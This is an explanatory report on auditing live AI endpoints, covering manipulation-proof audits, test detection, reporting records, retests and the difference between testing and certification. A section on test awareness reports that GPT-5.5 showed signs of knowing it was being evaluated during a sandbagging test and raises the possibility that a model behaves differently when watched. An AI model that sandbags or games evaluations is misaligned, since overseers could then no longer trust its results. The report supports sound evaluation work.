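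A provider can treat a tester differently without supplying a special model if its systems can identify the tester. The account name, the network address or a well-known benchmark question may be enough. An hourly request containing only the letter "x", which Chauvin and colleagues use to track log probabilities, would also be easy to spot. They point out that a provider could keep its responses to such requests the same while changing everything else. They report no case of this and note that a provider would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and serious damage to its reputation if someone found out.

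Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang set out the theoretical problem in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022). They consider a company that may change its model after an audit, provided that the new model still gives the recorded answers to the audit questions. Let $h$ be the audited model, $S$ the set of audit questions and $\mu(h)$ the quantity that the auditor wants to know, such as the share of unsafe answers. An estimate $\hat{\mu}$ is manipulation-proof, within a margin $\varepsilon$, if

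$$|\hat{\mu} - \mu(h')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every possible model } h' \text{ that agrees with } h \text{ on } S$$

Whether an auditor can achieve this depends on which models are possible. Suppose a bank approves every loan applicant whose income is above a fixed threshold between 0 and 100,000 dollars. An auditor can ask about an income of 50,000, then 25,000 or 75,000 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. After ten questions she knows the threshold to within about 100 dollars. If the bank keeps to a rule of this kind, it can't change many other decisions without contradicting one of its ten answers.

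A large language model is much more flexible. A provider could train it to answer 300 known questions about children's medicines safely and still leave it unreliable on thousands of others. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing questions does better than random sampling, unless the auditor already knows something about the models. The tester therefore needs to draw new questions at random for each test and keep the provider from learning them in advance.

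Publishing the test questions lets other people check a study, but it also lets the provider prepare for the next one. A team can publish half of its questions and hold back the rest for a retest. If the share of unsafe answers falls from 9% to 1% on the published half and stays at 9% on the half held back, the provider has probably fixed the reported cases and little else, possibly in good faith.

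The theory assumes that the audited answers came from the model everyone else was using. This assumption also fails if the provider's systems detect test requests and send them to a different model. Suppose ordinary users get unsafe answers to 9% of their questions, but the systems detect two thirds of a tester's requests and send them to a model that gives no unsafe answers. The tester will then measure an unsafe answer rate of 3%.

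A tester can check whether a provider treats her differently by sending the same 300 questions at the same time from her own account and from an ordinary account that the provider has no reason to connect with her. If her account gets 9 unsafe answers and the other gets 27, the gap of 6 percentage points is about three times its standard error. Using several accounts of each kind would be better, because a provider may send accounts to different servers for reasons unrelated to testing, as happened with Anthropic's routing bug. If the results match, the provider may be treating both accounts alike, or it may have recognised both as a tester's.

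### OpenAI's 16-token minimum

A provider's change can make monitoring harder whatever the reason for it. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a 16-token minimum for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues, whose method needs only one token, list the minimum as an obstacle, but they had no evidence of OpenAI's motive.

The 16-token minimum would be a weak defence against monitoring. At the prices the researchers used, asking for 16 tokens every hour instead of one raises the yearly cost from 14 cents to about $1.70. OpenAI's own interface still accepted requests for fewer tokens, and a company that wanted to stop this kind of monitoring could stop returning log probabilities. An ordinary technical or commercial reason therefore seems at least as likely as an attempt to block monitoring, though nobody outside the company can confirm one.

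### When the model notices the test

A model can also react to the content of a test, and using a new account won't prevent that. One concern is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 questions in a context suggesting that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. Answering wrongly could have helped the model avoid those outcomes.

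According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two versions of the question-answering test and 99.6% on another sandbagging task. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning. In 52% of the samples with the sandbagging context, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model was aware of an alignment evaluation, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

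The contrast suggests that the context revealed that this was a test. It's therefore unclear how far the correct answers show what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed that a high score would have these consequences. A model might answer correctly because it has no tendency to sandbag, or because it suspects it's being tested.

The samples without clear signs of awareness are somewhat reassuring. Almost no answers were wrong, so if about half of the samples in every task showed no such signs, nearly all of those must have been correct too. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI also has an interest in how people read this result, although the company itself describes the 52% figure as a reason for caution.

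Testers can reduce the problem by making tasks more realistic, and they can measure part of it. A tester could give an agent the same job with and without an obvious clue, such as a folder named "eval". If the agent reports its mistakes more often when the clue is there, its results on obvious tests are a poor guide to its normal behaviour. If the clue makes no difference, the tester has ruled out only the effect of that particular clue.

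### Ordinary accounts and privileged access

Someone testing GPT-5.5 from an ordinary account would have seen the correct answers but not the reasoning that complicated them. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. Privileged access can also include server logs, fixed versions of a model, and versions with the safeguards switched off.

| What might go wrong | What an ordinary paid account offers | What privileged access offers |
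|---|---|---|
| The provider supplies a special version | The version sold to customers | A fixed version, though the tester may have to trust the provider that customers get the same one |
| The provider's systems recognise the tester | A chance of going unnoticed | No secrecy, but logs could show how the systems handled each request |
| The model notices the test | Only its answers, and perhaps a summary of its reasoning | Reasoning traces that may show the model discussing the test |

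Ordinary accounts provide better evidence of what customers receive, while privileged access is more useful for finding out why a model behaves as it does or what it could do without safeguards. Testers need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, tries to make such tests more representative by using versions as close as possible to the planned release, with the same tools and reasoning settings.

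A team with privileged access can also send a random sample of its questions through ordinary accounts after the release. If the two sets of answers agree, the rest of its findings are more likely to apply to customers.

Governments may be able to demand more access than a private evaluator can negotiate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, describes draft EU rules that would let the European Commission, when evaluating a model, access its weights, its hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The EU's AI Act itself mentions only access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

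### Terms of service and safe harbours

Testing from an ordinary account can break the provider's rules. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and testing safeguards requires such attempts. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

A suspension can also bias the results. If a tester works from mild prompts to severe ones and the provider closes the account after 120 of 200 planned attacks, the results will lack the 80 most severe. Sending the prompts in random order avoids this problem. The threat of suspension may also deter some research altogether, because a team that depends on one company's models has a reason to avoid questions that might annoy that company.

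In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI companies for a legal commitment not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for that work.

Because criminals could claim to be researchers, the proposal would let independent bodies, such as universities, vet applicants, and would give people whose accounts have been suspended an explanation and an appeal. The drawback of vetting in advance is that the provider can recognise an account registered for research. With an appeal process, a researcher can work from an ordinary account and identify herself only if it is suspended.

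Evaluators with privileged access can settle these matters by contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, recommends that these contracts cover access rights, security, independence and legal protection. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to cut off a review after it turns up something worrying. The paper also warns that giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could weaken the review's credibility.

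### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the announcement of its launch event, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and RAND, among others. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025 and sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations.

According to Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard, evaluators must at least be able to send the model any queries they choose, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and revise their tests, and enough time to do the work properly. The standard requires "analytic autonomy", meaning that evaluators control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. It also sets conditions for transparency about methods.

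These conditions make it harder for a provider to steer an evaluation, but they don't show that the findings are right. An independent team can still use a bad judge or too few prompts. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, and its account of how it meets the standard is useful to readers but self-reported.

Adan and colleagues argue more broadly that organisations that already had the resources wrote most of these standards, and that the standards may not suit evaluators elsewhere. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili. They were credited as co-authors, but the tests ran on another institute's platform, and the public record doesn't show that Kenya ran any models or had a right to repeat the tests. A list of participants can therefore make an evaluation look more widely checked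 than it was.

Payment is a separate problem, since an evaluator paid by a company may hope for more work from it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and an evaluator's findings, but the companies could still have influence if the Forum chose the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also treats separating who pays from who evaluates as central to financial independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) asked experts what independence and qualifications the EU should expect of external evaluators.

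### What to disclose about the relationship

Readers often can't tell what relationship an evaluator had with the provider. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described the evaluation and the evaluators, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they had been chosen and paid.

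Many of the 20 were developers' reports on their own models, where a reader can guess who paid. But seven came from Apollo, METR and the UK's institute, and all seven scored zero on selection and payment. The scores measure disclosure, so a zero means that a reader couldn't check for a conflict of interest, and doesn't suggest that anyone had one.

For a test of a live model, a report should answer these questions:

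- Did the testers use ordinary paid accounts, research accounts or special access? If the provider supplied the model, did it say in writing how that version differed from the public one? Who actually ran the tests?
- Who paid for the work, including free credits, and did any tester have a financial interest in the provider or a competitor?
- When did the provider learn about the test, and had it seen the questions? Could it have linked the accounts to the testers?
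- Did the provider see a draft, and could it change, delay or block publication? Did it have the power to end the testers' access if it disliked the findings?

The team that tested questions about children's medicines could cover most of this in a few lines: "We used four ordinary paid accounts under our own names. The provider didn't know about the study until 20 March, when we sent it our results. It gave us no money or credits, and none of us has a financial interest in it or its competitors. It read a draft and pointed out one wrong date, which we corrected. It had no right to delay or block publication, but it could have closed our accounts at any time."

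## What should a report of live results contain?

The medical team described its accounts and funding, but readers also need to know what the team sent, what came back and when. Several institutions have published advice on this, but most of it covers AI tests in general, so it leaves out details that matter mainly when a provider can change the model.

### Guidance from national institutes

A team that follows NIST's AI 800-2 should cite it as a draft, with its date. NIST published the draft in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests of language models and is written mainly for the technical staff who run them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, NIST called for voluntary adoption and set a 31 March deadline for comments. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version by late November, when it released another draft for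 comment, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

NIST advises evaluators to document their settings, state the uncertainty, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, according to Princeton University's comment on the draft. NIST treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want it to make transcripts a prerequisite for judging the safety of AI agents. When they checked the transcripts of a customer-service test, the most common violation they found was a wrong charge or refund, which the final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

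The table compares what two other sources advise on the details that matter most for a live endpoint: the July 2026 best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the post from ISED, the Canadian department. The last column lists what a team testing a live endpoint should add.

| Detail | International Network | ISED | Worth adding for a live test |
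|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version | Version | The name requested and the name returned, for every call |
| Provider | Name and any known serving details | Not mentioned | Any reseller or gateway, and the region |
| Measurement window | No explicit request, though the glossary lists time stamps as metadata | Not mentioned | First and last request, with time zone |
| Settings | All inference, prompt and scoring settings | Settings that could affect results, such as temperature and prompts | Which settings the provider doesn't let the tester choose |
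| Safeguards | On or off, with the reason, and any jailbreaks tried | Not listed as a setting | Refusals by label, and any fallback model |
| Raw logs | Keep the full logs of the model and the judge | Not mentioned | A way to show that nobody has edited them |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors or intervals | Confidence intervals | Whether the endpoint changed during the test |
| Interpretation | Out of scope | Where results may not generalise | A date after which to check again |

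The International Network's document also excludes tests of safeguards, tests of what a model tends to do, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It covers agents only in part and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. A team reporting how often a chatbot flatters its users can therefore use the document's advice on logging, but will find no advice there on what the logs would show. The Network also does not say which recommendations a team with little money should follow first.

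None of this guidance binds an independent tester. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to an obligation. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity (whether results hold outside the test). But the code binds only the AI developers who sign it, not outside teams testing their endpoints. A journal, funder or client could make any of this advice a condition of publishing or paying for a study.

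### Reporting cards and what they reveal

Researchers have also designed voluntary standards for reports. Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues used to score 20 evaluation reports, include who the evaluators were, what access they had and how they were chosen. STREAM covers how developers' own reports describe tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. A good description of such a test can still omit details that an outsider's report on a live endpoint needs, such as which reseller passed on the requests.

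*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published results from existing databases and shows readers what is missing, because evaluators rarely fill in new forms by hand. Its reporting framework draws on a review of 52 papers, and the team also interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations. The cards give no grades and set no pass mark. A researcher sees a list of missing settings, while a policy reader sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

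The cards also show which test each score came from. If someone claims that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", the card shows that the figure is an accuracy score from Artificial Analysis on a version called MATH-500. Without those details, a reader could easily compare it with a score from a different version.

The database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Reuel and colleagues grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method, and checked whether each included the minimum details needed to rerun the test. Ordinary tests require only the temperature and the output limit, while tests of agents also require the harness, the plan and the run limits. At least one required detail was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every combination for agents lacked both the plan and the run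 limits.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic details, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

These percentages describe the database, and some of its results came from scraped leaderboards. An evaluator may have published a temperature that the leaderboard left out, but someone who finds the score there still can't see the settings that produced it.

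The minimum is also too low for a live test. A report could meet it by including the temperature and output limit but not the date of the test. The software maps variants of a model's name, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", to one stable identifier. This helps readers find all the results for a model, but it can remove the distinction between the alias "gpt-4" and the dated snapshot "gpt-4-0613". Anyone looking for a silent change therefore needs the exact name in the original record.

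Few results have been independently checked. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported scores, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. That threshold takes no account of sampling variation, so some of the 94 differences may be due to chance, and a reader can't tell which ones without the settings.

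### A complete record of an invented study

Suppose the medical team runs a second study in September 2026, with 200 new questions about children's medicines. It sends each question once a day for five days to an endpoint called "e-chat" (an invented name). The table shows the record the team publishes with the results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate how often e-chat gives unsafe answers to parents' questions in English |
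| Prompts | Three pharmacists wrote 300. We used 20 to set up the harness, 20 as a control set and 200 for the study, and kept 60 unsent for a retest |
| Model name requested | e-chat (an alias) |
| Model name returned | e-chat-2026-08-20, on all 995 study requests that got a response |
| Route | The provider's own API, at its European address, with no reseller. Responses don't name the region that produced them |
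| Measurement window | Monday 14 September 2026, 08:02 UTC, to Friday 18 September, 17:41 UTC. The log has a time stamp and request ID for every attempt |
| Order | A new random order each day, spread over the working day |
| Parameters | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort, 8,000 output tokens, all other options at the values listed in the settings file. The service doesn't accept a random seed |
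| System prompt | "You answer health questions from members of the public." |
| Tools and memory | None |
| Safeguards | The provider's defaults, with no fallback model |
| Harness | Version 1.4.2, code commit 7c1e90b |
| Failed calls | 14 first attempts failed (9 timeouts after 300 seconds, 5 server errors). We retried each once, and 9 succeeded |
| Results | 62 unsafe answers, 902 safe answers, 31 refusals, 5 requests with no response |
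| Judge | j-large-2026-06-11 (requested and returned), temperature 0, rubric version 3. It flagged 97 of 964 answers |
| Human check | Two other pharmacists read all 97 flagged answers and a random 200 of the rest. They judged 62 of the flagged answers unsafe and none of the 200 |
| Control set | 20 prompts, ten times each, scored in the same way: 14 unsafe answers out of 200 at the start and 17 out of 200 at the end |
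| Raw files | Prompts, responses, errors and judge output, with the SHA-256 hash of each file, published on 18 September |
| Access and funding | One ordinary paid account. The university paid the £38 in fees. No credits from the provider and no financial ties to it or its competitors |
| Contact with the provider | We sent it the results on 21 September and publish its reply with this record |

Several entries help rule out mistakes. The team kept its set-up prompts separate because questions are no longer a fair test once a tester has adjusted the harness to do well on them. The International Network calls testing on such questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that nobody later counts a trial run as a result. The code commit identifies the exact version of the harness,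 including changes too small to get a new version number.

The control set helps show whether e-chat changed during the week. The unsafe count rose from 14 to 17, a difference well within the range of chance. With 200 answers each time, the team would almost certainly have noticed if the rate had tripled, but could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 9%. The control set also can't detect a fault that began on Tuesday and ended on Thursday, so the record includes a time stamp for every request.

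The pharmacists checked a random 200 of the 867 answers that the judge left unflagged and found none unsafe. Up to about 1.5% of the unflagged answers, or 13, could still be unsafe. The true number of unsafe answers could therefore be as high as about 75 instead of 62.

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. Anyone who downloads the logs next year can recompute the hash and compare it with the one from 18 September. A match shows that nobody has edited the file since the team published the hash, but it doesn't show that the team recorded the answers honestly. The request IDs help to check that, because the provider can look them up if it still has its own logs.

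The team can then state its finding in three sentences:

"Between 14 and 18 September 2026, we sent 200 questions in English about children's medicines to e-chat once a day, through the provider's API and without web search. Of the 1,000 requests, 62 (6.2%) received an answer that two pharmacists judged unsafe, with a 95% interval of 3.4% to 9.0% for similar questions in that week. We did not test the provider's app, weekends, other languages or any later version of e-chat."

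Only 24 of the 200 questions ever received an unsafe answer, and five of those received one every day, so the calculation treats the five answers to each question as related. This makes the interval wider than it would be for 1,000 independent answers. A journalist in a hurry is most likely to cut the third sentence, so the date and the words "through the provider's API" should stay in the first sentence.

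### When to retest

Some events should prompt a retest straight away:

- The endpoint returns a new model name, or the provider announces a new version or a redirection.
- A test for silent changes raises an alarm.
- The provider says that it has changed the relevant safeguards or fixed the reported problem.
- Another team follows the record and gets a result too different for chance to explain.

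A quiet endpoint needs a retest date too, because the team may not hear of a change. One way to choose the date is to decide how large a chance of an unnoticed change readers can tolerate. If changes arrive at random at a rate of $r$ a year, the chance of at least one reaches $a$ after

$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-a)}{r}$$

years. Across all the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, $r$ was 0.86. For a 20% chance, $t$ is 0.26 years, or about 95 days. At the rate they found for Fireworks, about 2.2 changes a year, it is only 37 days. These rates come from a limited set of providers and count only changes that the method could detect. Three months is therefore a reasonable first guess for an endpoint with no record of its own, and a team should shorten it when a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone.

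The team can begin a retest with the control set, which takes 200 requests. If the results clearly differ from the earlier ones, the team should run the full study again. Similar results are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, particularly if the provider has changed a filter that none of the 20 control prompts would trigger. After a reported fix, the team should also send some of the 60 unsent questions, because the provider has already seen the others.

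Retesting takes time and money, and many academic teams move on after publishing a paper. If nobody intends to retest, the report can say so and give a date after which readers shouldn't treat the finding as current. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer that sets a premium from the 6.2% figure needs to know whether anyone has checked it since September.

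### Marking and correcting an old result

If e-chat changes in December, the September finding will be out of date but not wrong. The team should leave the result online and put a dated note beside the number, for example: "Last tested 18 September 2026. Since 2 December, e-chat has returned a different model name. We have not tested the new version." A note on a separate news page would do little good because people copy the number from the results page or the data file.

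Evaluation Cards has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, retired or replaced. Reuel and colleagues leave developers to fill it in, but nobody had done so for any benchmark in their database. Even if developers did, the field would cover only the model or benchmark, so testers would still need to state the status of their own results.

A correction should state what changed and why. Suppose a doctor reads the archived answers and shows that the pharmacists used the wrong weight for a child in one question, so five of the answers marked "unsafe" were safe. The team should change the count from 62 to 57 and publish the old figure, the new one, the reason and the date together. It should keep the earlier version available so that readers who find both figures can work out why they differ. If the error affects the conclusion, the team should also contact anyone it knows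 has relied on the finding. Sarkar's withdrawal of the claim about DeepSeek and Zhipu is a good example because it gives the cause of the mistake, a 60-second timeout.

A version number helps readers see what kind of change a team has made to its results. The International Network recommends numbering evaluations like software, with separate parts of the number for redesigns, additions and bug fixes. A team could number its results the same way, using "version 1.0.1" for a corrected mistake and "version 2.0.0" for a new test.

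Corrections also have to reach copies of the result. A correction on the team's own website may never reach a leaderboard, slide or news story unless someone reports it there. EvalEval, the coalition behind Evaluation Cards, invites people to report wrong or missing numbers in a public discussion or through the correction path on each record.

### Giving the provider a chance to reply

A provider's logs may show problems that a tester can't see, such as the tester's software closing the connection too early or one faulty server producing most of the bad answers. Asking the provider for comment before publication may therefore prevent a false accusation. ISED recognises that developers may need detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, but doesn't describe a process for their replies.

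The medical team could send e-chat's provider the draft report, the full record, and the 62 unsafe exchanges with their request IDs. The team could ask whether any facts are wrong, whether the provider changed anything between 14 and 18 September, and whether it has fixed the problem since. The team should also give a publication date, perhaps two weeks away, and say that it will publish with or without a reply.

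The team should correct mistakes that the provider can demonstrate. If the provider only objects to the conclusion, the team can print the objection and answer it. The team shouldn't let the provider choose the headline, remove an unsafe answer from the count or postpone publication indefinitely. If the provider needs more time to check its logs, the team can agree to one extension with a fixed end date.

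If the team notifies the provider before publishing the report, the provider may correct the 62 answers within days and then tell journalists that nobody can reproduce the finding. The team should therefore finish collecting data and publish the hashes before it makes contact. The provider's fix is still good for parents, and the report can mention it: "The provider says it changed e-chat on 25 September. We have not tested the change." If the danger is serious, the team should tell the provider as soon as it has confirmed the problem, even if that spoils a later part of the study.

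### What to withhold, and who can check it

Publishing everything makes a study easier to check, but it can cause harm. ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous technical content, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons; methods that get around a model's safeguards; and test questions that developers could use in training. It suggests replacing dangerous data with a description of how the evaluators made and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples.

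Withholding a few questions can help reveal whether a model has trained on the published ones. ISED argues that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce this risk substantially, because developers can generate many similar questions from those they can see. It acknowledges that evaluators haven't agreed on how much to withhold.

A live test reveals its questions to the provider, even if they have never appeared on the internet. The medical team kept 60 questions unsent for this reason. Providers differ in how long they keep the prompts they receive. Unless a contract stops the provider from storing or training on test prompts, a team that repeats a study every three months will need a steady supply of new questions.

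Withholding test questions also makes it easier to mislead readers. If a team says that a chatbot failed 40 of 50 secret tests, readers can't see whether the questions were fair or whether the team left out 200 that the chatbot passed. They have even less reason to believe the result if the team works for a competitor. I think the medical team has no good reason to hide the questions it has sent, since they contain nothing dangerous and the provider already has them. A team with a working jailbreak has a much stronger case for secrecy, but it should say what it has withheld and why.

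A trusted second party can check the hidden material for everyone else. ISED suggests that governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies could receive sensitive details under suitable controls. It also says that members of the International Network are well placed to hold private test sets, but doesn't describe how an outside team could ask one to do so. A university group with the right expertise and no ties to either side may be easier to find.

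The tester should publish a hash of the complete files before choosing a checker, so that she can't remove awkward results later. The checker receives the files, recomputes the hash, recounts the results and rescores a random sample without seeing the original scores. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the checker can also send some of the hidden prompts from its own account. The checker then publishes a short statement of what it did, such as "We rescored 60 of the 995 responses and disagreed with one."

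A sample of that size can detect widespread errors. If a share $b$ of the records is wrong and the checker examines $m$ at random, the chance of finding at least one error is $1-(1-b)^m$. With a sample of 60, the chance is about 95% if 5% of the records are wrong, but 45% if only 1% are. Only 62 of the 995 responses counted as unsafe, and a random sample of 60 would include about four of them, so the checker should also reread all 62.

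The tester can let the public check individual records while keeping the others secret. Before publishing, she adds a long random string to each record and hashes each record separately. The random strings stop anyone from confirming a guess at a short prompt by hashing it. If a critic later asks about record 417, she can release that record with its string, and the critic can confirm that it matches the published hash.

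## When does a test report imply certification, and how can it avoid doing so?

The medical team counted 62 unsafe answers to 1,000 requests and let readers decide whether that was too many. A newspaper could still run the headline "Chatbot fails child safety test", and a rival provider with a lower count could advertise that it "passed". Neither statement would be true, because nobody had set a pass mark. Readers who see "pass" or "fail" tend to assume that someone with authority has judged the product and is still monitoring it.

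### Testing, certification and accreditation

International standards bodies have already defined terms for such judgements. The table paraphrases definitions from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), and adds invented examples.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of something by following a procedure | Counting e-chat's unsafe answers to 200 questions |
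| Inspection | Examining something and determining whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones | A pharmacist judges whether e-chat's dosing advice is "clear to a parent" |
| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating it objectively to find out how far requirements set beforehand are met | A reviewer compares the provider's update records with its written policy |
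| Attestation | Issuing a statement, based on a decision, that requirements have been shown to be met | A signed statement that e-chat met a 5% limit on unsafe answers |
| Certification | Attestation by a third party about a product, service or other object | An independent body signs that statement |
| Accreditation | Attestation by a third party that an assessment body is competent and impartial | A national body confirms that a laboratory can run such tests properly |

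The standard calls a statement a declaration when the provider signs it. A hospital that tests e-chat before buying it is a second party, because it has an interest in using the product. So is a consumer group that represents patients. The standard has no special term for a second party's attestation. A university team with no stake in e-chat is a third party and could in principle certify it, but it doesn't do so just by publishing a count.

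Accreditation is easy to misread because it applies to the assessor, not the product being assessed. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* describes how ANAB, a US accreditation body, accredits laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers to ISO/IEC 17065, among other standards. A test by an accredited laboratory does not accredit the chatbot it tests, and the laboratory stays accredited even if it finds that half the chatbot's answers are wrong.

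### What a live test lacks

A certificate needs several things that the September study of e-chat didn't have.

| Part | What a certifier would need | What the e-chat study had |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | A published limit and a definition of "unsafe" | A definition but no limit |
| Identified object | A version and configuration that the provider commits to supplying | An alias, and the version name that the provider returned |
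| Decision rule | A rule, fixed in advance, for handling uncertainty | A confidence interval |
| Authorised decision-maker | Someone with the authority to decide, who didn't run the test | Nobody |
| Surveillance | Repeat checks for as long as the certificate is valid | A retest, if the team has the money |
| Withdrawal | The power to suspend or cancel the certificate | A note beside the old result |

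The decision rule can matter as much as the limit. Suppose a certifier allows at most 8% unsafe answers. The study estimated e-chat's rate at 6.2%, with an interval of 3.4% to 9.0%. E-chat passes if only the estimate must be within the limit, but fails if the whole interval must be. If its true rate were exactly 8%, it would pass about half of all tests under the first rule and about one in forty under the second. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that says whether something conforms is therefore expected to have a documented rule for taking uncertainty into account.

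A company can also hold a genuine certificate for something other than its model. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for the management system through which an organisation develops or uses AI. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, points out that such standards cover procedures and governance but don't specify the measurements needed to show that a model performs within acceptable limits. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore still run a chatbot that gives wrong doses.

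### Badges, grades and borrowed authority

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) shows how a title can make a set of scores look like a certification. The research group gives 17 language models letter grades for respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of harmful actions, "in conformity with the EU AI Act". That phrase may describe the test, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the models comply with the law. A note underneath says the data are preliminary.

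EuroSafeAI does not indicate which grade earns the certificate, or whether any of the 17 models holds one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A for 81 points and Claude Opus 4.6 a B for 79, because the boundary is at 80. EuroSafeAI says it weights four criteria equally, but it lists only three scores for each model (74, 100 and 68 for Sonnet 4.6), and the overall score matches their average. This discrepancy may simply reflect unfinished work, and would be unremarkable in a table called "Preliminary scores for 17 language models".

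Readers can also mistake a company's grade for a grade of its model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six domains, including risk assessment, and gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A clinic manager might take Mistral's failing grade as a test result for its chatbot, or the top company's grade as a reason to trust its chatbot's medical answers.

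A true statement beside an institute's logo can mislead readers. An advertisement for GPT-5.5 could accurately include the words "Tested by the UK's AI Security Institute", and most readers would take them as a recommendation, even though UK AISI's testers got past the model's safeguards. The present tense causes a similar problem. "E-chat gives fewer unsafe answers than its rivals" has no date, so it seems to stay true even after the provider changes the endpoint.

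In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and governments encourage this confusion by describing AI evaluations as if they were standards. A formal standard is a technical procedure that experts agree on and, usually, a recognised body approves. Many evaluations have not gone through such a process, and the companies that sell AI help to design and promote them. Abdu and Jacobs illustrate the marketing value with headlines about GPT-4 passing the bar exam, which is different from being able to practise law. Official names also mix the two ideas. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations central to its planned work.

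### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, comes closer to a certification scheme than most AI tests. It has a written assessment standard, hidden prompts, official tests and penalties for misusing the results. The first full version covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain how it turns responses into a grade. An automated evaluator first finds the percentage of a system's responses that violate the standard, $S_{\text{system}}$. For most grades, the benchmark then divides this by the percentage for a reference system:

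$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

The reference score is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The last column of the table assumes this score is 2%.

| Grade | Threshold | Violating responses if the reference is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | $S^*$ of 0.5 or less | Up to 1% |
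| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | $S^*$ from 1.5 to 3 | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more | 6% or more |

One "Good" system can therefore give nearly three times as many violating responses as another. A system's grade can also change even if the system stays the same. A system that violates the standard in 0.9% of responses is "Very Good" against a 2% reference, but only "Good" once better small models have brought the reference down to 1%. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, because it raises expectations as the field improves. But it means "Good" rates a system relative to other models and doesn't set a fixed limit on harm.

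MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists v1.0 results for 15 systems from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor; none was graded Excellent. Mistral Large 24.11 was graded Fair through its API and Good with output moderation added, so any report of a grade for "Mistral Large" needs to state which safeguards were in place. The Claude entries include a dated version, but GPT-4o is listed only as "GPT-4o (API)".

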